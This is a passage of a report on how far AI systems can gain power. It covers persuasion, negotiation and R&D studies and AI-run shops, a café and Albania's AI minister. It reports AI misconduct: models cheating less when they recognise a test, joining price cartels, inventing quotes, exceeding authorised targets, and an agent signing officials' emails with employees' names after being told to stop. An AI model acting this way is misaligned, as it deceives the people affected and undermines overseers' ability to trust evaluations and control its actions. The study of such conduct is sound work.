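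A harder problem is that the models often recognize that they are in a test. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that reasons this way may cheat simulated people but treat real ones decently. Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the test, including how the test models demand for each product. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable 5.2 suspected that the event was staged. 新智元 notes that this was a fair guess, since the published description of the test mentions suppliers that fail or cheat.

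Other agents may behave better because they think someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one task and a few days' work. If it holds more widely, good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence of how a newer model behaves elsewhere, because the model can tell when it is being tested.

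Anthropic's audits point to the same difficulty. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the company looked inside its models for signs that they had recognised a test and let this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them, but cheema criticises the company for publishing little about whether recognising a test made them behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can tell whether these agents would treat real people better or worse than their behaviour in the Arena suggests.

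The developers describe their models more favourably. TechFeed notes that shortly before the press reported on Opus 5's cartels, Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the company's most aligned. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both companies were describing other tests and were not replying to Andon Labs. Anthropic's claim is compatible with the Arena results, because a model that seldom deceives on average may still do so often when deception gives it an advantage.

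Developers seem able to change this conduct from one model to the next, though it has not improved steadily. Lying stopped with Opus 4.8 and returned with Fable 5. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 refused them all but still invented quotes. Models have also refused to collude for different reasons. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused because ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 also refused, but Andon Labs found that it seemed worried about getting caught. That motive would be least reliable under the conditions of premise 4, when people can no longer do much to punish an AI.

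## Measurements of AI at persuasion, negotiation, coordination and research

An AI that bankrupts a simulated company may still be better than most people at winning an argument or haggling over a price. Running a company takes many skills, and a final bank balance cannot show which ones the AI lacked. Researchers have therefore also measured some of the strategic tasks in premise 1 separately. The best of this work is on persuasion, where AI has faced highly skilled persuaders.

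### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond the change in a control group, which chatted with an AI about something non-political.

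Most of the human persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These live opponents were a much harder test for the AI than the 30-to-60-second videos of human advocates used in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

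| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI produced a shift of about 13 points, or nearly 14 in the study with the coached debaters. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI's average.

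Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment also stopped people from pasting in text, to keep them from using AI. A politician could use an AI assistant, so the result shows that unaided people lose to AI, but not how well people with AI would do. If both sides use the same few models, the developers gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

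Developers can make models more persuasive at the expense of accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, however, some persuasive models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

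False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and conversation partners who made more false claims seemed only slightly more dishonest. A campaign that cares only about results therefore has little reason to make its claims accurate, unless a journalist or a court is likely to check them.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money, but donating an extra 21p is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or a career.

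Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading may not matter to a campaign that reaches voters the week before an election. Someone who needs support for years would have to keep talking to people, which an AI can do cheaply if they are willing to listen.

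*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue covertly against their user's view of universal basic income whenever they could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation in a survey experiment. The subject rarely came up naturally in people's conversations.

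This is reassuring about secret mass persuasion, at least on a subject that few people discuss, but less so about AI advisers. An adviser does not have to wait for a subject to come up, because the people it advises ask about it. Every month Tarn's directors ask their agent about buying, and a minister who consults an AI about a tax wants to hear arguments about that tax. An adviser may also need to persuade only a few people.

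### Negotiation

The most informative experiment on negotiation compares AI with AI. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees traded belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent with $100 to spend then did all the bargaining for each employee, who could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

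Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, only one of which counted. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus made about two more deals each than employees with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with an average price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another version a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

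A wholesaler that paid 12% more than its rivals for everything would soon be out of business. That percentage probably would not carry over to Tarn's trade, though, because second-hand bicycles leave more room for haggling than carrots do.

Employees represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while employees with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Anthropic could see the disadvantage only because it sold the same goods several times with different agents. A company that negotiates a contract once has nothing to compare it with, and could keep losing money to a better-represented rival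 without finding out why.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to its results, so the losers would have needed a better model to catch up. If that holds for larger deals, bargaining power will depend partly on who can afford the best AI, or who its developer allows to use it.

No human bargained against the agents, so the experiment cannot show whether either model is better than a skilled negotiator. The agents also made mistakes that few people would make for themselves, such as buying an employee the same snowboard he already owned. Because the market was a friendly one among colleagues, it left out much of what makes commercial negotiation difficult, including threatening to leave, judging whether the other side is bluffing, and protecting a relationship that both sides will need next year.

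Human negotiating skill also matters less as AI comes to need people less. In the first example from bargaining theory, cooperation adds 50, and an excellent human negotiator might get 30 of that. Once cooperation adds only 3, the same negotiator can gain at most 3.

### Coordination

*Project Deal* also tested, on a small scale, coordination, which is one of Ngo's two routes from intelligence to power. The agents had to find buyers for more than 500 listed items without a set procedure, and they managed it. But no group of people did the same job for comparison, and matching buyers to sellers is much simpler than running a ministry.

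Copies of the same model also bargained against each other in the experiment when they worked for different people. In the markets that used only Opus, one copy asked $75 for the folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. This fits the broken price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, where the agents also had separate interests.

Ngo's argument needs evidence about copies that share a goal. To test them fairly, researchers could give the same large job to a team of copies, a team of different models, a team of people, and a single agent with as much computing power as a whole team. Without the single agent for comparison, a team might appear to coordinate well when it had only used more computing power. The job should also include some unfamiliar problems, to show whether the copies all make the same mistakes.

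AI can also help people coordinate. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a group wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement that they might all accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants generally preferred its statements to those by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

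Better mediation might help competitors who would all prefer to slow down, but they would also need a way to enforce what they agreed. Without one, Tarn and Calder could easily endorse a joint statement about keeping human buyers and then each break it the following week. Whoever supplied the mediator would also have some influence over the statement's wording, particularly if the parties stopped writing their own drafts.

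### Creating technology

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an AI is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task, and it will complete some of these tasks every time and others never.

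In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

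Ngo thought that the tasks that matter most for power take six months or a year. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, or a little over five doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, a public model would be able to do tasks of that length in about 19 months, in the middle of 2028.

One reason to distrust this calculation is that the measurements behind it are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move the date by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while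 difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which counts against Ngo's guess that every tenfold increase in length would be about equally hard.

The larger problem is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. The people METR hires start with no knowledge of the project, like new employees, and someone who already knew it would finish sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and have no answer that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on what their models can do in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

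A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would add another year and a half to the calculation if progress were as fast on real work as on tidy programming tasks. Naam argues that progress on real work is slower, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. If so, AI may reach a horizon of 1,000 hours on tidy programming tasks well before it can run a six-month research project.

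AI may have more difficulty with work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can often check a program or a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was worth choosing. These results are modest evidence that Christiano was right about which goals AI would find harder.

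People still choose much of the direction, but AI is making them faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. Some worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this good evidence for that one task, but the trial was a pilot and its result may not carry over to other kinds of research.

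METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at a whole company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times from other ways of analysing the scores, and 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

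METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 instead of 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but calls its estimate of AI's share very uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at the company saw signs that this might change soon.

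Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

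For now, most of this power goes to the people who run the laboratories. An organisation whose researchers work twice as fast gains an advantage over its rivals and the governments that try to supervise it, even if its AI has no goals of its own. Those researchers may then end up like Tarn's buyers, approving experiments they no longer have time to understand.

### Power over years

The East India Company and Cortés gained power through alliances, which are very different from short conversations with strangers. None of the experiments above tests whether an AI could win office, build a coalition or hold people's loyalty for years. The longest attempt at persuasion lasted eight weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced politicians, salespeople and negotiators, or anyone the audience already knows and trusts, might do better against AI than the people they recruited.

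An AI would have some advantages in politics, such as being able to remember every conversation with every supporter and answer them all at once. But allies want to know that a promise made today will still be honored in five years. Developers replace their models every few months, so a politician who made a deal with one model would have no assurance that its successor would keep it. An AI that worked through a company or a party might overcome this, because people already trust institutions to outlast the individuals who speak for them.

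| Task | Best current evidence | Is AI ahead of skilled people? | What these studies leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | AI shifted views by about 14 points and coached debaters by about 10 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Yes, in short text conversations between strangers | Speech, high stakes and persuaders whom people already trust |
| Negotiation | The stronger model got better prices (Anthropic) | Unknown | Agents against expert human negotiators, and deals with large stakes |
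| Coordination | 69 agents made 186 deals without a set procedure (Anthropic) | Unknown | Teams of copies against teams of people on the same job |
| Research with checkable answers | Horizons of up to 27 hours (Kinniment and colleagues) | Usually level or ahead in coding and optimisation | Projects that take months |
| Research that needs judgement | METR's staff found no AI-designed test useful (Newsroom America) | No | Choosing a research direction that proves right years later |
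| Politics | No direct test in these studies | Unknown | Winning office, building coalitions and holding loyalty |

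## Case reports: real businesses and public offices given to AI

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, although none of the experiments above tested AI in politics. Several companies have also let AI agents run real shops, a café and online businesses. These cases show what people will hand over to AI, and what they keep, when real money, staff and customers are involved. Most of the results come from the companies that ran the trials, which get publicity from striking successes and almost as much from funny failures.

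### The vending machines

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Staff from Andon Labs filled the fridge and posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius. Its emails could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

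Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It agreed to stop, but started again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought AI middle managers could plausibly appear soon, because an AI does not have to be perfect to be good value.

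Andon Labs later ran seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 and no meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Customers had far more influence over the agents running these shops than the agents had over them. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another created its own board of directors and made a customer the chairman.

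Staff also reviewed some of the agents' actions. A reviewer stopped an email that one agent had drafted asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms. Andon Labs saw agents try to expand into new markets, which is normal for a business, but saw none refuse to be shut down. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents this easy to fool would have had little success resisting.

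The results then improved. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the second phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports Andon Labs' claim that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025.

At about the same time, a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, which included a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Staff at the AI companies had also tried to trick their machines, often several times a day. Profit therefore seems to have depended partly on how hard customers tried to trick the agent, and a business open to the public can't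 select only customers who won't try hard.

In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better with the vending machines. No human ran a matching machine for comparison, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human would earn nearly four times as much as the best AI in its simulated version. He may be right about an office fridge, where there is little to decide. In the same interview, he said AI did worse in more complicated businesses, and he guessed that a company like Walmart was about two years from being replaceable.

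Lichtenberg also describes an agent that bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference. Journalists tried to make it fail beforehand, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. When one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused. This doesn't show that the agent would resist shutdown in general, because an agent doing this job should refuse such requests from outsiders. The refusal is little evidence of how it would have treated the same order from Andon Labs, which could simply have switched it off.

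### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs next gave AI agents businesses that needed employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired two people. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and snacks.

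In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, one of the two employees said that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end of her telephone interview, which she found jarring. Her legal position was ordinary, however, because Andon Labs is her employer and guarantees her pay. The people Luna manages therefore do not depend on it for a living.

In August, news sites reported that Luna had fired a worker. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs finally asked it to check its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, but people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson commented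 that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna also has less control of the shop floor than its title suggests. It kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. Slashdot quotes the clerk telling *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and he described Luna as an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores its requests, though he calls it a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has some of the real authority because he can see the shop floor directly.

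By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an *SFGate* reporter quoted on Slashdot. At that rate, the rest would last less than eight months, but the lease had more than two and a half years left. The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and thought its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If so, its losses are partly advertising costs, and its sales include purchases by visitors who came to see the AI. Luna acknowledged such visitors in *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, and added that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease.

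Andon Café opened in Stockholm in the same month, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs again signed the lease and employed the staff. Mona worked out which permits the café needed, advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants and hired two. It also found suppliers and charged a customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of about $4,659 in the first two weeks. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained in early May.

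Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries.

Mona's emails to the alcohol licensing office matter more. It signed them with the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did so again with another employee's name. Mona may have disobeyed, read the instruction too narrowly or, like Luna with its attendance policy, forgotten it. The café's owners had the right to give the order, but giving it once was not enough to control the agent.

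Mona sought the licence so that it could sell more drinks, and nothing suggests a larger plan. But it used a person's name without permission because a human name carries weight with officials. Bayern's proposals for AI-run companies rely on a person agreeing to lend a signature, whereas Mona did not need anyone's agreement because the office accepted a typed name.

The programmer Simon Willison objects that suppliers and officials never agreed to take part. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send it back. He thinks a person should approve anything an agent does that affects outsiders. This rule would have caught the false signatures, but it would also have given a human much of Mona's job.

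In September 2026, technews reported that the shop and the café were still losing money, partly because of high rents and wages. Andon Labs says both businesses improve with each new model and expects them to become profitable.

### Companies that buy or start businesses for AI

Earlier "AI chief executives" had little to do. The spirits company Dictador gave the title to a robot called Mika, but PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* notes that people at the company still made the major decisions.

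Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has gone further by buying small online businesses for its AI to run. In July 2026 it planned to buy one for up to $1 million and double that business's revenue within six months. By November it owned three, all run by a network of agents called Steve-001. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Before the first purchase, NextView, a Skyfall investor, wrote that people would also sign legal paperwork and file taxes.

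Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports results supplied by Skyfall. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business and was about 3% below its level at purchase at another. The third was too new to judge. The percentage increase means little without the amounts, since a rise from $2,000 a month to $4,554 would also be 127.7%. Revenue can also rise while a business loses money, if the owner spends more on advertising than the new sales bring in. The result would be more convincing if Skyfall published profits and compared the business with similar ones bought and run by people.

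Stanciuc also describes two of Steve's agents passing a website update back and forth because neither would take responsibility for it. Steve changed its own rules so that a third agent now settles such disputes. A human manager would do much the same, but whoever writes an organisation's rules also decides much else about how it runs. Skyfall's owner would have to read the new rules to know what had changed.

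In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent called Saul a working iPhone app, an unlocked computer, an email address, a bank account with $250 and a card with $100. Saul was told to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

The company reported in its headline that Saul lost $447, but the balances fell from $350 to $250.50, a loss of $99.50. That is the exact price of a campaign in which Saul paid 50 people to test the app and gave them an incentive to buy it. The other $347.50 cannot have come out of the $350 and must be something else, such as the cost of running the model. One day is too short to judge a business, but it does show how Saul behaved near a deadline. Saul sent the app's testers a stream of emails and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours.

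Since September 2026, people outside Andon Labs have been able to apply to have AI run a business through Pion, the platform the company uses for its own. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and it gives agents email, a telephone, banking, a browser and computers. According to technews, Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues for building strong automatic monitoring first.

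In late November, three AI models started 15 businesses that ran on Pion, and all 15 lost money. Faisal reports that they made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total, not counting computing costs. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, mostly permit reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but still ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent hardly anything, so the ranking favoured the agent that did the least business. The agents also had only three days to find customers, before Christmas trading peaked.

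### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new government. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the state's public services website. Rama said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, and that this would free them of corruption.

Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament, meaning any adult citizen, become a minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" rather than appointing Diella under that rule, so Rama kept the legal powers and the blame. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional. Under the procurement law in force at the time, the ministry or other public body making the purchase decided each award, and losing bidders could appeal to a commission of people.

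Diella therefore had much less power than its title suggested. In October 2025, Rama announced a modest next role for it, saying it would have 83 "children", assistants that would take notes for his party's members of parliament.

Even if Diella did choose the winners of tenders, someone would have to set its criteria, supply its data and maintain it. The government's information technology agency was responsible for that work. In December 2025, a court put the agency's director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. The case was about people rather than Diella, but an official who wanted to favour a bidder might find it easier to influence one system than dozens of tender committees.

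Two other governments have made similar appointments. The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as a non-voting adviser from January 2026. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, gave an AI system a vote on its board. This gives the system more formal authority than Diella has, though the human directors can outvote it. Delaware and UK law would not recognise an AI system as a director.

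### The bank account, the signature and the off switch

| Case | Money | Signature | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | $100,000 and a card from Andon Labs | Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff | Andon Labs |
| Andon Café | A budget from Andon Labs | The same, though Mona also used employees' names | Andon Labs |
| Steve-001 | Skyfall owns the businesses | People sign legal documents | Skyfall |
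| Saul | $350 from Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs set up the accounts | Bottleneck Labs, after 24 hours |
| Diella | No budget of its own | The prime minister is responsible | The government |

In most of these cases the AI could spend money, but people provided that money and could refuse to provide more. No agent earned enough to do without this funding. That dependence limits an agent's influence, but the limit would weaken as soon as a business made a steady profit, because an owner is less likely to interfere with an agent that brings in money than with one that keeps asking for it.

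Identity checks limited the agents more often than their owners did. Websites blocked Saul as a bot, and it struggled for hours to pay for anything. When it could not post on a patients' forum, it asked the forum's founder to post for it, and he agreed. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth, while Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one. Mona was able to submit its seating application to the police because their website did not require BankID, the electronic ID Swedes use to sign official documents.

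Most of these barriers exist to stop spam and fraud, not to keep AI out of management, and companies have begun to remove them for paying customers. One of Saul's cards came from a firm that makes cards for AI agents, and each business on Pion in November had its own US bank account. If a government wanted human signatures to remain a check on AI, it would have to require them deliberately and verify the person behind each one better than the Stockholm licensing office did.

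The off switch worked in all these cases because the people in charge had little to lose by using it. If Andon Labs closed the café, Stockholm would lose one café and the baristas would still have a contract. Stopping Tarn's agent would have meant losing customers to Calder, but competition did not drive most of these experiments. Andon Labs wanted to study AI and attract attention, and Rama wanted to look tough on corruption. The cases are good evidence that people will give AI control of a business when little is at stake, but they cannot show whether anyone could take back control of an important one.

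Skyfall comes closest to testing that. Its businesses have paying customers, and it said in advance that any workers at a company it bought would get a "generous departure package". If the former owner and staff leave, the business loses the people who know how the product works. Skyfall's owner can overrule Steve today at the cost of some revenue. But if only Steve maintained the software and dealt with the customers for a few years, switching it off might mean closing the business.

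## Usage data, surveys and elections: how much control has moved and how people respond

Businesses run entirely by AI are rare, but AI agents now do part of the work in many ordinary companies. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to many developers' models, and its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the service's tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may reread its own work dozens of times to finish one task, so this share probably exaggerates how much of the work agents do. The share also does not show who decides what agents work on.

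### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how people supervise AI agents, much of it about Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause and users' growing trust may have been another.

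By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. New users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Tarn's buyers similarly began to approve orders after a glance. But the experienced Claude Code users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. They look more attentive than Tarn's buyers, who were changing only one order in fifty by the time the managers cut review. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or a correction, though others happened because Claude was slow or was doing too much.

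When businesses connected their own software to Claude, people supervised complex work less often. A human was involved in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex ones. Across a sample of nearly a million actions, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions itself, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff check the results later. About half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it. If agents did as much of the work in lending or medicine, fewer mistakes would be reversible.

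### Doing the work and deciding what it is for

An AI agent can carry out most of a job while people still decide what the job is. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

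People who knew their subject got more from the agent. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's, and experts' sessions were roughly twice as likely to end in a success that Anthropic could verify. People who were competent but not expert had most of that advantage, and a programming background made little difference. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must follow can therefore direct work she could not do herself. This counts against the idea that people lose control as soon as they stop doing the work.

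The 70% figure probably overstates people's share of planning across all use of Claude Code, because the study left out sessions with no human participant, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Anthropic also found that businesses that connected their software to Claude mostly automated tasks, whereas in slightly more than half of conversations on its chat service, people were learning, asking for feedback or improving a piece of work with Claude.

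Anthropic has handed more of its own work to AI than most companies have. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Over the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter. Either the volume rose more than fivefold in a few months or the two figures count code differently. Neither figure measures how much more useful work was done.

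The volume still matters for supervision. An engineer who read everything she contributed in 2024 could read about 2% of the current volume at the same speed. Anthropic uses Claude to check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they take effect, so the same family of models writes and reviews the code. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineers are less likely to be informed, so some real authority passes to Claude even if the engineers set every goal.

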